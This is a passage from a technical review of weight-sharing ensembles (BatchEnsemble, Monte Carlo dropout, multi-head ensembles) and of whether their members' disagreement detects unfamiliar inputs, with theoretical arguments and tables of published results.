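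Wen and colleagues explain the trend by arguing that, with little data, the weights stay close to their starting values, so how diverse the members are at the start determines how diverse they are after training. This is close to the reasoning behind the constant-kernel limit. Their explanation also implies that an ensemble whose members start out alike would not benefit in the same way.

### Changing only the starting scalings

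Fredsgaard and Schmidt came closest to running the missing experiment. In their main comparison of starting scalings, random signs gave far more disagreement than scalings centred on one, but the random-sign ensembles also trained about three times as long, which could explain the difference. Their runs with different validation images for each member rule out this explanation.

In those runs, the ensembles with Gaussian scalings trained for longer than those with random signs, probably because information about each member's validation images leaked to it through the shared weights, so the stopping rule took effect later. The table compares disagreement, measured as mutual information on the test images, in both set-ups.

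| Starting scalings | Same validation images: disagreement | Epochs | Different validation images: disagreement | Epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N(1, 0.1²) | 0.007 | 12 | 0.011–0.012 | 52–53 |
| N(1, 0.5²) | 0.026 | 14 | 0.017 | 58–59 |
| Random signs | 0.106 | 40 | 0.104–0.106 | 27–37 |

Members disagreed at least four times as much when the starting scalings were random signs as when they were drawn from N(1, 0.5²), whichever ensemble trained for longer. The deep ensemble's disagreement was 0.086. These results are strong evidence that the starting scalings matter and that a rank-1 design can produce plenty of disagreement. But Fredsgaard and Schmidt did not test unfamiliar images, so we can't tell from their results whether the extra disagreement is useful.

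Part of the effect may also come from batch normalisation, which rescales each channel to a standard variance. Fredsgaard and Schmidt gave each member its own normalisation layers. When such a layer directly follows an output scaling, it cancels a positive scaling but preserves a change of sign. Random signs may therefore have had an advantage that the infinite-width theory does not account for.

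The starting scalings are not the full explanation either. With the same N(1, 0.5²) scalings, disagreement on CIFAR-10 was about ten times higher here than the 0.002 that Zamyatin and colleagues measured. Differences in network and accuracy could explain some of this gap.

Weight decay is another candidate. Zamyatin and colleagues used a weight decay of 5 × 10⁻⁴ and mention no exemption for the scalings, which Wen and colleagues did not penalise individually. With momentum of 0.9, the initial learning rate of 0.05 is effectively 0.5, so decay initially removes 0.025% of a scaling per step. Over the whole schedule, a scaling that received no gradient from the loss would shrink to about 7% of its starting value.

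Weight decay would shrink the differences between members unless their gradients maintained them. It would also shrink the common part of the scalings, but the gradients may restore that part because every member needs a usable signal. This could help explain why the MNIST members became more alike during training. Random signs are less vulnerable because decay shrinks a scaling without changing its sign.

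A decisive experiment would therefore involve training the ResNet-18 from both kinds of scalings, with and without weight decay on the scalings. It could also include networks of different widths. According to the theory, widening the network reduces interference between members when the scalings have mean zero, but not when they have mean one. If size were the main problem, widening the network should help in both cases.

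Scalings centred on one remain in use. The benchmark in *probly* (2026) builds BatchEnsembles of ten members, with scalings that have a standard deviation of 0.5 for CIFAR-10 and 0.1 for ImageNet. It copies the shared weights from an existing base model, which may explain the choice, since scalings near one roughly preserve what a trained network has learned and random signs would disrupt it. However, scalings near one also make the members start out similar.

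Gillis and Trappenberg describe BatchEnsemble's members as nearly identical in general, because the scalings make only small changes and the shared gradient overwhelms them. This description does not fit random signs, which give any two members opposite signs on about half their weights. Even scalings drawn from N(1, 0.5²) do not make small changes at the start, since the factor multiplying each weight has a standard deviation of 0.75. The factor's mean of 1 is common to all members.

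### Whether the small disagreement is still useful

An ensemble with low disagreement can still retain the uncertainty signal. In the ResNet-18 experiment, the BatchEnsemble's average divergence was five times as high on SVHN as on CIFAR-10, compared with about seven and a half times for the deep ensemble. The 95% interval for the BatchEnsemble's divergence on SVHN runs from 0.004 to 0.016, so its true ratio could be anywhere from about two to eight.

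The AUROC of 0.888 scores the averaged prediction, so it does not show how well disagreement ranks the images. Disagreement makes up only 2% of the total entropy, so the averaged prediction would look much like a single network's however well disagreement ranked the images.

We also can't calculate an AUROC for disagreement from the average divergences, so the disagreement could be small but informative, or almost useless. If the divergences on each dataset were exponentially distributed, the averages of 0.002 on CIFAR-10 and 0.010 on SVHN would give an AUROC of 0.83, compared with 0.88 for the deep ensemble. But the averages would also be 0.002 and 0.010 if 0.2% of CIFAR-10 images and 1% of SVHN images had a divergence of 1 and the rest had zero. The AUROC would then be 0.504, barely better than guessing.

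Finding out would only require scoring each image by its divergence. Counting differing labels would work poorly, because members that almost always choose the same label would give nearly every image a score of zero.

There is some indirect evidence that disagreement is useful when the scalings start as random signs. Wen and colleagues tested BatchEnsemble on contextual bandits, in which a system repeatedly chooses an action and learns only the reward for that action. At each step, the system acted on one member's predictions, so the differences between members determined how much it explored.

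Regret measures how much less reward a system earns than it would have earned with the best choices. On a scale where random choices score 100, a BatchEnsemble of eight members averaged 33.95 over five tasks, and eight separate networks averaged 34.91. The results varied widely between runs, so they show only that BatchEnsemble was competitive. Good predictions also reduce regret, so the test does not isolate the value of disagreement.

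### Tabular data

Experiments on tabular data have been more favourable to BatchEnsemble. *Evaluating Prediction Uncertainty Estimates from BatchEnsemble* used random signs and ten members, in networks with two hidden layers of only 32 neurons. It created a shift by reserving extreme values of two important features for the test set.

On California housing data, the variance across members rose from 0.001 to 0.073 for BatchEnsemble and from 0.001 to 0.386 for a deep ensemble. Both had a mean squared error of about 0.03 on the shifted test set. BatchEnsemble's variance was therefore closer to the actual error, although the deep ensemble had a slightly better likelihood score.

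On Adult, a dataset for predicting income, the shift hardly changed either ensemble's disagreement, measured here as mutual information. It rose from 0.007 to 0.009 for BatchEnsemble and from 0.027 to 0.031 for the deep ensemble. BatchEnsemble was often as good as the deep ensemble at identifying difficult cases, but that test used total uncertainty, which includes outcome noise.

*Evaluating Prediction Uncertainty Estimates from BatchEnsemble* suggests that convolutional networks' reuse of weights may explain the poor results on images, but acknowledges that this cannot explain those of the fully connected MNIST network. The starting scalings could explain both, since the tabular study used random signs and Zamyatin and colleagues did not. The tabular study also tried making the members' starting scalings exactly orthogonal, but this did no better than random signs, as we would expect from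 the theory.

The most accurate version of *TabM* belongs to the independent regime, even though the scalings in its last hidden layer start at 1. Each member has its own output layer, and the independent random weights in these layers have the same effect as output scalings with mean zero. The starting covariance and the cross-member kernel therefore both vanish in the infinite-width limit. If the members shared their output weights, the ensemble would be in the collective regime.

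The trained members did make different predictions. In a simplified version of the model, each member overfitted compared with an ordinary network, but their average generalised much better, which could not have happened if their predictions had been identical. But the experiments measured predictive performance, and *TabM* leaves uncertainty estimation and OOD detection to future work.

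## Monte Carlo dropout

Dropout also gets several predictors out of one network, but without learning any scalings. During training, it sets each neuron's output to zero with a fixed probability, the dropout rate, and draws a new pattern of zeros (a mask) for every example. Dropout was designed to reduce overfitting, and practitioners normally switch it off after training. Monte Carlo (MC) dropout leaves it on, runs each input through the network several times with different masks, averages the predictions and uses their spread as a measure of uncertainty.

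Each dropout mask defines a member, so MC dropout is a weight-sharing ensemble in which only the shared weights are trained. Velikanov and colleagues treat it as a BatchEnsemble with untrained output scalings and no input scalings. A single trained network can supply any number of members, each of which requires one forward pass.

### The Bayesian reading

The usual justification for MC dropout comes from *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation* (Gal and Ghahramani, 2015). Dropout defines a distribution over networks in which random columns of the weight matrices are zero. The paper shows that training with dropout and weight decay in effect makes this distribution as similar as possible to the posterior of a deep Gaussian process, a stack of Gaussian processes that each feed into the next. On this reading, each pass uses a network sampled from an approximate posterior.

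The predicted variance is the variance across passes plus a constant 1/τ for outcome noise, where

τ = q l² / (2nλ)

Here q is the probability of keeping a neuron, l is a length-scale set by the prior, n is the number of training examples and λ is the strength of the weight decay. The constant is the same for every input, so only the variance across passes can identify unfamiliar ones.

Gal and Ghahramani tested this on about 200 measurements of atmospheric carbon dioxide, using networks with four or five hidden layers of 1,024 neurons. Beyond the period covered by the training data, a network with dropout switched off predicted implausible values with no indication of uncertainty. MC dropout's predictions were also wrong there, but their spread grew with distance from the data when the activation was ReLU, and stayed bounded when it was the hyperbolic tangent.

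### Why 0/1 masks are collective

A 0/1 mask has a nonzero average, q, so dropout with ReLU belongs to the collective regime, as Velikanov and colleagues expected. The mean square of the mask is also q, so the ratio U₁²/U₂ that sets the correlation between members is q²/q = q. Most software divides the surviving outputs by q to preserve their average size, which leaves the ratio unchanged.

For a dropout rate of 10%, the recursion for ReLU networks becomes c_next = 0.9 × κ(c), again starting from c = 1. The table gives the correlation between the network's outputs under two dropout masks before training.

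| Dropout rate | 1 hidden layer | 2 layers | 3 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.76 | 0.71 |
| 20% | 0.80 | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.53 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.22 |

A 20% dropout rate gives the same correlations as BatchEnsemble scalings drawn from N(1, 0.5²). With 10% dropout and four hidden layers, the variance between masks is 1 − 0.71 = 29% of what it would be for independent members.

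### Masks drawn afresh at every step

Ordinary dropout almost never trains the same mask twice, and the masks used at test time are also new. Velikanov and colleagues did not derive how this affects disagreement. The argument below is an inference from their kernel, not a published theorem, and it assumes squared loss and a kernel that stays constant during training.

Let m be any mask, and suppose that a training step uses the mask s_b for example b. The output with mask m then changes by

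Δf_m(x) = −(η/n) Σ_b B(x, x_b) (f_{s_b}(x_b) − y_b)

where B is the kernel between two different masks and n is the number of examples in the step. In the infinite-width limit, B is the same for every pair of different masks, so the right-hand side does not depend on m. Every mask receives the same update, and the difference between any two masks keeps its initial value throughout training, even on the training inputs. The average over masks can fit the data while the individual masks go on disagreeing about it.

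This argument takes the width to infinity first, then the number of masks. To see how the limit arises, suppose that training reuses a fixed set of M masks. For 10% dropout and four hidden layers, the kernel recursion gives a cross-member kernel of 0.47 times a member's own kernel. The mean prediction then trains at 1 + 0.47(M − 1) times a member's own rate, while differences between masks shrink at 0.53 times that rate. The table shows values at the point when the mean prediction's error on a training input has fallen by 99%. The last column uses the earlier example with one training input, where k is 0.9 for a familiar test input and 0.1 for an unfamiliar one.

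| Masks in training | Share of the difference left on the training input | Variance at the unfamiliar input relative to the familiar one |
|---|---|---|
| 4, reused | 36% | 3.3 |
| 50, reused | 90% | 1.2 |
| 1,000, reused | 99.5% | 1.01 |
| New at every step | 100% | 1 |

With fresh masks, only the spread of the untrained network remains. In a ReLU network without biases, doubling every input value doubles every output under any mask. The correlation between the outputs under two masks is the same for every input. The variance across masks therefore depends only on the length of the input vector and is proportional to its square. If all images had the same length, this score would have an AUROC of 0.5.

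A theorem by Sicking, Akila and colleagues (2020), in *Characteristics of Monte Carlo Dropout in Wide Neural Networks*, supports the description of the untrained network. They proved that when the random weights are fixed and only the masks vary, the outputs converge to a Gaussian process as all the layers widen together. They sketched an extension to trained networks, arguing that the weights of a very wide network change little during training relative to their size, but left the proof to future work.

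The dependence on length also offers another explanation for the carbon dioxide experiment. The data were centred, so moving beyond the end of the training period also made the input larger. Even without training, the spread would grow there in a ReLU network and stay bounded in a hyperbolic tangent network, whose activations saturate. Gal and Ghahramani's networks may have learned more than this, but a growing spread alone does not show it.

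### The amount of data

Critics of the Bayesian reading had already objected that the spread of dropout predictions need not shrink as data accumulate. Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018), in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, proved this for the simple case where every training example is copied many times. Copying does not change the average loss, so the weights that minimise it stay the same. Since the dropout rate is fixed, the distribution of predictions also stays the same, whereas a posterior would normally narrow if the copies were real new observations.

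The proof keeps the weight penalty fixed. In Gal and Ghahramani's formula, doubling n at a fixed τ halves the weight decay λ. But a weaker penalty allows larger weights, so halving λ is no reason to expect a smaller spread.

Verdoja and Kyrki (2020), in *Notes on the Behavior of MC Dropout*, worked out the spread for the simplest possible network, which adds up K weights and drops each with probability p_d. After training to convergence on targets with average ȳ, the variance across masks is

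V = K p_d (1 − p_d) ȳ² / (K − K p_d + p_d)²

The formula includes neither the number of training examples nor the noise in the targets. For K = 500, p_d = 0.2 and ȳ = 10, it gives a variance of 0.050. Verdoja and Kyrki measured 0.058 in a trained network, and 0.076 when they made the targets noisier. The variance grows with the square of the predicted value, so a system with a fixed threshold would tend to abstain on large predictions even when the inputs are familiar.

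They found similar behaviour in a small non-linear network. When the targets were noise around a constant and the last layer had a bias, training set the weights to zero and the bias to the constant, so the predictions had no spread. Without that bias, the spread was the same at every input and depended on the dropout rate.

Their formula and the fresh-mask argument describe different stages of training, which is why V falls roughly as 1/K in the formula, while under the argument the spread never changes. The expected squared loss is the squared error of the mean prediction plus the variance across masks, and minimising the variance slowly makes all the weights equal. In this network, the mean approaches its target about K(1 − p_d)/p_d times as fast as the differences between weights disappear, or 4,500 times as fast with 500 weights and 10% dropout. Widening the network at a fixed training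 time therefore preserves the initial spread, while training a network of fixed width for long enough removes it.

Neither stage makes the spread depend on the amount of data. A score that doesn't change when examples are duplicated could still be larger far from the data than near it, which is what abstention requires. In the wide limit with fresh masks, dropout's spread doesn't have this property either.

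Trained networks depart from that limit. Sicking and colleagues trained a network with seven hidden layers of 1,000 neurons and 20% dropout on Fashion-MNIST, and ran single images through it 30,000 times. Before training, the signals in the last hidden layer had a Gaussian distribution across dropout masks. After training, about 40% of the neurons still had Gaussian distributions, another 40% had skewed distributions and 20% had much heavier tails. The tails were lightest for training images, heavier for test images and heaviest for images made by superimposing two training images, though they varied widely among images of the same kind.

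Shuffling the trained weights roughly restored the original behaviour, so the tails came from structure the network had learned. This suggests that dropout can respond to unfamiliar inputs through feature learning, which the constant-kernel limit leaves out. But Sicking and colleagues rescaled every distribution to a standard width, so their result concerns the shape of the distributions and does not show that the variance, the usual score, was larger on unfamiliar images.

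*Concrete Dropout* (Gal, Hron and Kendall, 2017) replaced the 0/1 masks with a continuous approximation so that training could adjust the dropout rate, which otherwise requires a search over many values. This gave better-calibrated uncertainty. However, each layer uses the same rate for all inputs, so learning the rate does not directly help to separate unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones.

### Centred and fixed masks

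Velikanov and colleagues tested dropout on CIFAR-100 with Gaussian masks instead of 0/1 masks. They varied the average of the masks and whether training reused them.

| Average of the masks | Masks during training | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | New at every pass | Trained well, members highly correlated |
| 0 | New at every pass | Hardly learned anything |
| 0 | Fixed set, also used at test time | Trained well, members weakly correlated |

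The masks centred on one had a spread of 0.1. If this is the variance, as the paper's notation elsewhere suggests, U₁²/U₂ is 0.91, almost the same as for 10% dropout. The ensemble's accuracy rose only modestly as members were added, then levelled off.

The fresh-mask argument predicts the failure with zero-mean masks. Every new mask receives the same update, and for zero-mean masks the kernel B in that update is zero, so training with one mask does not improve predictions with the others. With a fixed set, each mask is reused, so training can correct the errors made with that mask. The best number of masks in the fixed set grew with network width, as it did for BatchEnsemble.

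Applying fixed zero-mean masks only to the last hidden layer takes much less computation, because the members share the outputs of all earlier layers. An ensemble of 50 took about 10% longer to compute than a single network. Accuracy rose by about 2 percentage points at the best ensemble size, roughly ten members, compared with about 5 points for a BatchEnsemble with scalings in every layer. Infinitely wide members would be independent in both designs, so the difference is an effect of finite width.

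Fixed masks can be useful even if their mean is not zero. Masksembles, which Velikanov and colleagues list among related methods, uses a fixed set of 0/1 masks and lets the designer choose how much they overlap. In the recursions, the overlap enters through E[u_α u_β], the share of neurons that both masks keep. If two masks each keep half the neurons independently, they share a quarter of the neurons, and the ratio of E[u_α u_β] to U₂ is 0.5. If they keep opposite halves of the last hidden layer, they share no neurons there, and both the covariance and the cross-member kernel are zero. The members are then independent in the wide limit, but each uses only half of that layer.

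Overlapping masks are in the collective regime, but reusing them still lets training remove the differences between their predictions on familiar inputs, as the four-mask row in the earlier table shows. So reusing masks may matter more for detecting unfamiliar inputs than making the members independent. Velikanov and colleagues did not test this.

### Disagreement on unfamiliar images

In practice, dropout disagreement rises on unfamiliar images. Zamyatin and colleagues included MC dropout in their comparison on CIFAR-10, with a dropout rate of 10% and four forward passes. They trained the full network and applied dropout only at test time. The fresh-mask argument still applies, because in the wide limit an update to the full network shifts the output under every random mask equally.

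| | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10C | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jensen–Shannon divergence, dropout | 0.022 | 0.088 | 0.122 |
| Divergence as a share of total entropy, dropout | 18% | 20% | 20% |
| Divergence as a share of total entropy, deep ensemble | 27% | 30% | 33% |

Dropout's disagreement was 5.5 times as high on SVHN as on CIFAR-10. On SVHN, it was also twelve times as high as the BatchEnsemble's, even though both methods are collective. But when Zamyatin and colleagues used the top probability of the averaged prediction to detect SVHN images, dropout had an AUROC of 0.884, compared with 0.893 for a single network, a difference well within the variation between seeds. Dropout did improve calibration, reducing the average gap between confidence and accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 3.4 to 2.1 percentage points.

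Softmax alone can produce the rise in disagreement, so the rise is consistent with the constant spread of the wide limit. As in the earlier two-class example, suppose that the raw outputs of two masks always differ by 1. The mutual information is then 0.030 if their average output is zero and 0.0012 if it is 4.6. For a small difference d, the mutual information is approximately p̄(1 − p̄)d²/8, where p̄ is the probability at the average output. The same raw spread therefore gives about 25 times as much disagreement where the network is undecided as where it is confident.

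Networks tend to be less confident on unfamiliar images, so a constant raw spread would produce more disagreement there. In the two-class case, that disagreement would also rank inputs in the same order as softmax confidence, apart from noise due to using only a few passes. The second row of the table fits this explanation, since dropout disagreement rose almost in proportion to total entropy, while disagreement's share of total entropy grew somewhat more in the deep ensemble. These are averages over whole datasets, so they can't show how disagreement ranks individual images.

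Gal and Ghahramani's best-known classification example has the same ambiguity. They rotated an image of the digit 1 in twelve steps and ran each version through a network 100 times. The prediction changed from 1 to 5 and then to 7, and on some of the images in between, the softmax probabilities varied widely across passes. They explain that this happens when the ranges of the raw outputs for different classes overlap. The ranges can overlap because the raw outputs vary more or because their averages are closer together. Comparing the variance of the raw outputs on familiar and unfamiliar images that have the same average confidence would show which cause is responsible.

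Regression avoids the problem because it has no softmax. *Uncertainty Quantification in Machine Learning for Engineering Design and Health Prognostics* (2023) found that dropout consistently had difficulty detecting OOD inputs. Its uncertainty estimates also changed with the dropout rate, training length and network size.

*Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* reports more favourable results. It scored the spread directly for networks that predict physical fields, such as the air pressure around a car. The networks learned their dropout rates, starting from 5%, and used no dropout in the final layer. On the car data, dropout, deep ensembles and a Gaussian-process method all generally gave higher uncertainty where errors were larger, although their ranking changed between datasets and measures. Softmax cannot explain that result, but output size might. If errors and dropout variance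 both grow with the predicted value, the spread will track the errors without responding to how unfamiliar the input is.

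## Several output heads on one network

A BatchEnsemble stores little more than one network but still runs the whole network once for each member. In a multi-head ensemble, the members share every hidden layer and each has its own output layer, called a head. One pass through the hidden layers computes the features for all the heads. With 512 features and ten classes, each head adds 5,130 parameters to a network that may have millions.

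In the NTK limit, the heads are as independent as separately trained networks. In practice, trained heads often make almost identical predictions, so multi-head ensembles are a clear case where the limit fails to describe real networks.

### Independent heads in the infinite-width limit

Let hᵢ(x) be the output of neuron i in the last hidden layer, which has N neurons. Head α computes

f_α(x) = (1/√N) Σᵢ a_αi hᵢ(x)

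where the head's own weights a_αi start as independent random numbers with mean zero and variance one. Before training, the covariance between heads α and β depends on the average of a_αi a_βi, which is zero. The heads' starting outputs are therefore uncorrelated.

During training, two heads can affect each other only through the layers below, because they have no output weights in common. Over those shared layers, the inner product of their gradients is

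(1/N) Σᵢ Σⱼ a_αi a_βj ∇hᵢ(x) · ∇hⱼ(x′)

The kernel recursion that Velikanov and colleagues derived is diagonal across neurons because the gradients of different neurons become orthogonal as the earlier layers widen. Only the terms with i = j remain. For two different heads α and β, each of these terms contains the factor a_αi a_βi, which has mean zero, so their average goes to zero as N grows. For a head paired with itself, the factor is a_αi², which has mean one, so the head still learns from its own errors.

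The ten outputs of an ordinary classifier also share every layer below the last, yet with squared loss in the infinite-width limit, training on one output's error leaves the other nine unchanged. The same holds for a multi-head ensemble, which is such a network with more outputs. *TabM* belongs to the independent regime for the same reason, since its members have separate output layers.

This independence requires each head's starting weights to be drawn separately with zero mean. If each head started as a copy of one pretrained head plus a little noise, the product a_αi a_βi would have a positive mean and the ensemble would be in the collective regime. If every head started at zero and trained on the same data, all the heads would stay identical.

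The neural tangent kernel limit predicts that the heads will disagree as much as the members of a deep ensemble if the starting weights are suitable and the shared layers follow the sum of the heads' gradients. Each additional member adds only a few thousand weights.

### Why trained heads converge

The prediction fails partly because real networks learn features. In the constant-kernel limit, each neuron's output changes very little during training, and the heads fit the data by adding up many small changes. In a practical network, the shared features change substantially. Early in training the heads make similar errors because they have the same labels, so their combined gradient favours features that help all of them. Every head then puts more weight on those features, so the learned part that their predictions have in common grows and their initial random differences become relatively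 small. In the feature-learning limit, the initial outputs vanish, so there are no differences to preserve.

Freezing the shared layers removes this joint learning but exposes the heads to another problem. Suppose that the features φ(x) are fixed and have d dimensions, and that two linear heads train on n examples with squared loss. Let δ be the difference between their weights. The labels cancel, as they did in the general equation for disagreement, which leaves

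dδ/dt = −Cδ, where C = (1/n) Σ_b φ(x_b) φ(x_b)ᵀ

If the training features span all d dimensions, which requires n to be at least d, C has no zero eigenvalues and δ shrinks to zero in every direction. The heads then agree on every input, including inputs unlike the training data. With 512 features and 50,000 training images, a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 easily meets this condition. In the infinite-width limit, the number of features exceeds any number of examples, so some differences between the heads always remain.

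The differences do not all disappear at the same speed. Along a direction in which the mean square of the training features is μ, the difference shrinks as e^(−μt). Take two features with mean squares of 1 and 0.01, a familiar input with features (1, 0.1) and an unfamiliar one with features (1, 1). If δ starts with variance 1 in each direction, the expected squared difference between the heads' outputs is:

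| Training time | Familiar input | Unfamiliar input | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.01 | 2 | 2 |
| 100 | 0.0014 | 0.14 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ | 2 × 10⁻⁹ | 100 |

At first, training makes the disagreement more informative because it removes differences along the direction that familiar inputs use most. After that, the disagreement keeps shrinking at a constant ratio. By the last row, mutual information computed in single precision would be lost in rounding error, although exact arithmetic would still rank the two inputs correctly.

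Cross-entropy also gives linear heads a convex loss, and weight decay gives that loss a single minimum, which all the heads approach. The argument doesn't cover heads with hidden layers, because their losses are not convex.

Members that branch earlier each have some features of their own. *Why M Heads are Better than One* (2015) introduced TreeNets, which share the lower layers and keep the upper ones separate. The best design shared only the first one or two layers and did better than fully separate networks. But branching that early loses most of the savings in computation.

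### Trained and fixed scalings in the last layer

The same convexity made members converge when Velikanov and colleagues trained scalings only in the last hidden layer. The correlation between members reached about 100%, even though the shared layers were training too, so they could not use this design to test their theorems about the last layer.

They got round the problem by freezing the scalings at their random starting values, which is the same as dropout with fixed masks in the last hidden layer. Member α then computes

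f_α(x) = Σᵢ φᵢ(x) u_αi cᵢ

where the features φᵢ and the output weights cᵢ are shared and trained, and the scalings u_αi are fixed. Training can no longer give all the members the same output weights. Where two members' scalings have opposite signs, their weights on that feature are opposite whatever the value of cᵢ. To fit the labels, the network has to find features that work with every member's fixed pattern.

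As the theory predicts, members were less correlated in a wider network and became more correlated as the mean of the scalings moved from zero towards one. Freezing therefore prevented the collapse, even though it removed trainable parameters. The experiment did not test whether the members disagreed more on unfamiliar images.

Averaging the members' scalings before computing the output gives the ensemble's mean output from a single head, but it discards the disagreement between members. A system that uses disagreement to decide when to abstain therefore has to compute every head.

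### Penalties that keep heads apart

An alternative to freezing weights is to add a loss term that penalises similarity between heads. In *Covariance Last-Layer Ensembles*, Gillis and Spadon (2026) compared two such penalties with unpenalised heads that differed only in their random initialisation. Most of their experiments used 32 heads on frozen features.

Gillis and Spadon first measured weight diversity, defined as one minus the average absolute cosine between the heads' weight vectors. It is 0 when all the vectors lie along one line and 1 when they are orthogonal. The diversity of plain heads was 0.037 on CIFARNet, a small convolutional network, and 0.038 on a WideResNet, but 0.273 on a ResNet-18. The heads trained on frozen features and shared the same convex problem. This explains the low diversity better than Gillis and Spadon's suggestion that the heads share gradients through the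 network below, because no gradient changed that network. The higher value on the ResNet-18 may mean that some differences between its heads had not yet disappeared.

The WideResNet's heads were nearly identical, but their mutual information still separated familiar CIFAR-10 images from house numbers with an AUROC of 0.845. An orthogonality penalty, which adds the mean squared cosine between heads to the loss, raised weight diversity from 0.038 to 0.970 but the AUROC only to 0.869.

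Heads can satisfy the orthogonality penalty without disagreeing. Adding the same number to the raw outputs of all classes leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged, so a head can add one vector to the weights of every class without changing any prediction. If each head adds a large vector orthogonal to those the other heads add, the weight diversity approaches 1 while the predictions remain the same. In a test on CIFARNet, ten heads with the penalty had a prediction variance of 0.05 × 10⁻³ on familiar images, compared with 22.1 × 10⁻³ for ten separate networks.

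The covariance penalty acts on what the heads compute. Each head gets an extra layer that turns the shared features into a short list of activations, followed by its output layer. Let Z contain the centred activations of all K heads, with D activations per head and one row for each of N images. The penalty is

(1/KD) ‖(1/N) ZᵀZ − I‖²

where ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries. It pushes the covariance between different activations towards zero and each activation's variance towards one. The heads therefore can't satisfy it by switching their activations off.

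The table gives the results for a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. The near images came from CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, which contain photographs of other classes, and the far images were digits, house numbers and textures. The score was mutual information for all three sets of heads.

| Score | AUROC, near | AUROC, far | FPR95, near | FPR95, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain heads | 0.812 | 0.858 | 0.900 | 0.900 |
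| Heads with orthogonality penalty | 0.843 | 0.892 | 0.769 | 0.343 |
| Heads with covariance penalty | 0.858 | 0.912 | 0.663 | 0.288 |
| Top class probability, one network | 0.859 | 0.909 | 0.531 | 0.282 |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | 0.887 | 0.934 | 0.430 | 0.218 |

Both penalties improved detection, and the covariance penalty improved it more. Heads with the extra layer but no penalty reached only 0.725 on near images and 0.758 on far ones, so the layer does not explain the improvement. But even the best heads' disagreement only matched the AUROC of the single network's top class probability, and its FPR95 on near images was higher.

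The nearest-neighbour score did best in every column. It measures how far an image's features lie from those of its 50th-closest training image, which requires storing and searching the features of all 50,000 training images.

### When more disagreement makes detection worse

Strengthening the covariance penalty kept making the heads more diverse, but detection peaked at a moderate strength of 0.5. At a strength of 4, the ResNet-18's AUROC fell to 0.765 on near images and 0.833 on far ones. The average gap between confidence and accuracy grew to as much as 0.206, from 0.008 at a strength of 0.5. The penalty applies to familiar images, so a strong penalty makes the heads differ on inputs where they should agree.

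On CIFARNet, even the moderate strength did harm. Gillis and Spadon trained the network on five CIFAR-10 classes, used the other five as near out-of-distribution images and house numbers as far ones, and compared ten-member ensembles.

| CIFARNet | Prediction variance on familiar images (× 10⁻³) | AUROC, near | AUROC, far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top class probability, one network | – | 0.623 | 0.723 |
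| Heads with orthogonality penalty | 0.05 | 0.644 | 0.679 |
| Heads with covariance penalty | 9.3 | 0.591 | 0.605 |
| Separate networks | 22.1 | 0.666 | 0.672 |

The covariance penalty restored a large part of the deep ensemble's disagreement and improved calibration, but it lowered the AUROC on both kinds of unfamiliar image. Even with separate networks, disagreement was a worse detector of house numbers than the top probability of a single network.

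Gillis and Spadon blame the quality of the features, since CIFARNet classified only about 81% of familiar images correctly. If the shared layers give an unfamiliar image the same features as a familiar one, each head makes the same prediction for both images, whatever penalty is applied to the heads. Results were similar in a text experiment that used frozen features from DistilBERT, a small language model. The AUROC for held-out newsgroup topics was 0.752 with the covariance penalty and 0.773 with the orthogonality penalty.

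An MNIST experiment compared frozen features with jointly trained ones and showed that the amount of disagreement can be only weakly related to its usefulness. The familiar images were the digits 0 to 4, and the unfamiliar ones were 5 to 9.

| Features | Heads | Prediction variance (× 10⁻³) | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | Plain | 0.124 | 0.888 |
| Frozen | Covariance penalty | 0.722 | 0.944 |
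| Jointly trained | Plain | 0.023 | 0.916 |
| Jointly trained | Covariance penalty | 0.058 | 0.969 |

Training the features together with the heads reduced the variance in both pairs, as joint feature learning should, and also improved detection in both. The best detector in the table had less than half the variance of the worst.

### A good ranking with a poor threshold

Plain heads on the ResNet-18 had a fair AUROC of 0.858 for far images, but the threshold that accepted 95% of familiar images also accepted 90% of far ones.

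An extreme case shows how the two figures can occur together. Suppose 10% of familiar images score higher than every unfamiliar image, and the other 90% score lower than all of them. The AUROC is then 0.90. A threshold that accepts 95% of familiar images has to accept half of the high-scoring group, and therefore every unfamiliar image, so the FPR95 is 1. A threshold that accepted slightly fewer than 90% of familiar images would reject all the unfamiliar ones.

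Heads could produce such a pattern if they disagree most on difficult familiar images that lie between two classes. The ResNet-18 misclassified 6% of familiar images, which is enough to fill the range above the 95% threshold. AUROC averages over all thresholds, including many that a system would never use, so a designer also needs the error rates at the threshold the system will use.

### Training heads to disagree on blurred images

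The covariance penalty makes heads differ on familiar images and relies on that difference growing on unfamiliar ones. A more direct approach is to choose the inputs on which the heads should disagree. *Breaking Diversity Collapse in Spiking Pseudo-Ensembles for Efficient OOD Detection* (Anumasa, Shah and colleagues, 2026) does this for satellite images. It uses spiking neural networks, whose neurons send discrete pulses, because these networks can save energy on suitable hardware.

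To find suitable inputs without collecting unfamiliar images, they first trained five separate networks on EuroSAT, a set of satellite images with ten types of land cover. They then distorted the images and measured the networks' mutual information, which was 0.023 on the original images, 0.033 after a rotation and 0.288 after heavy blurring. Noise also caused disagreement, but blurring preserved the broad layout of the scene.

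They then froze a trained network, attached five heads and blurred each training image with probability 0.3. The heads minimised

(average cross-entropy on clean images) − 0.3 × (Jensen–Shannon divergence on blurred images)

The first loss term trains every head to predict the correct label for clean images. The second rewards disagreement on blurred images, for which the heads get no labels. This reward is bounded because the divergence between five heads can't exceed ln 5.

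The table gives the results of using mutual information to separate EuroSAT from two collections of aerial photographs, UCM and AID. The networks were Spikformers, a spiking version of the transformer.

| Ensemble | UCM, AUROC | UCM, FPR95 | AID, AUROC | AID, FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five separate networks | 0.952 | 0.224 | 0.956 | 0.225 |
| Three networks, five plain heads each | 0.933 | 0.338 | 0.944 | 0.284 |
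| Three networks, five agree-disagree heads each | 0.960 | 0.258 | 0.965 | 0.205 |
| One network, five agree-disagree heads | 0.947 | 0.219 | 0.949 | 0.216 |

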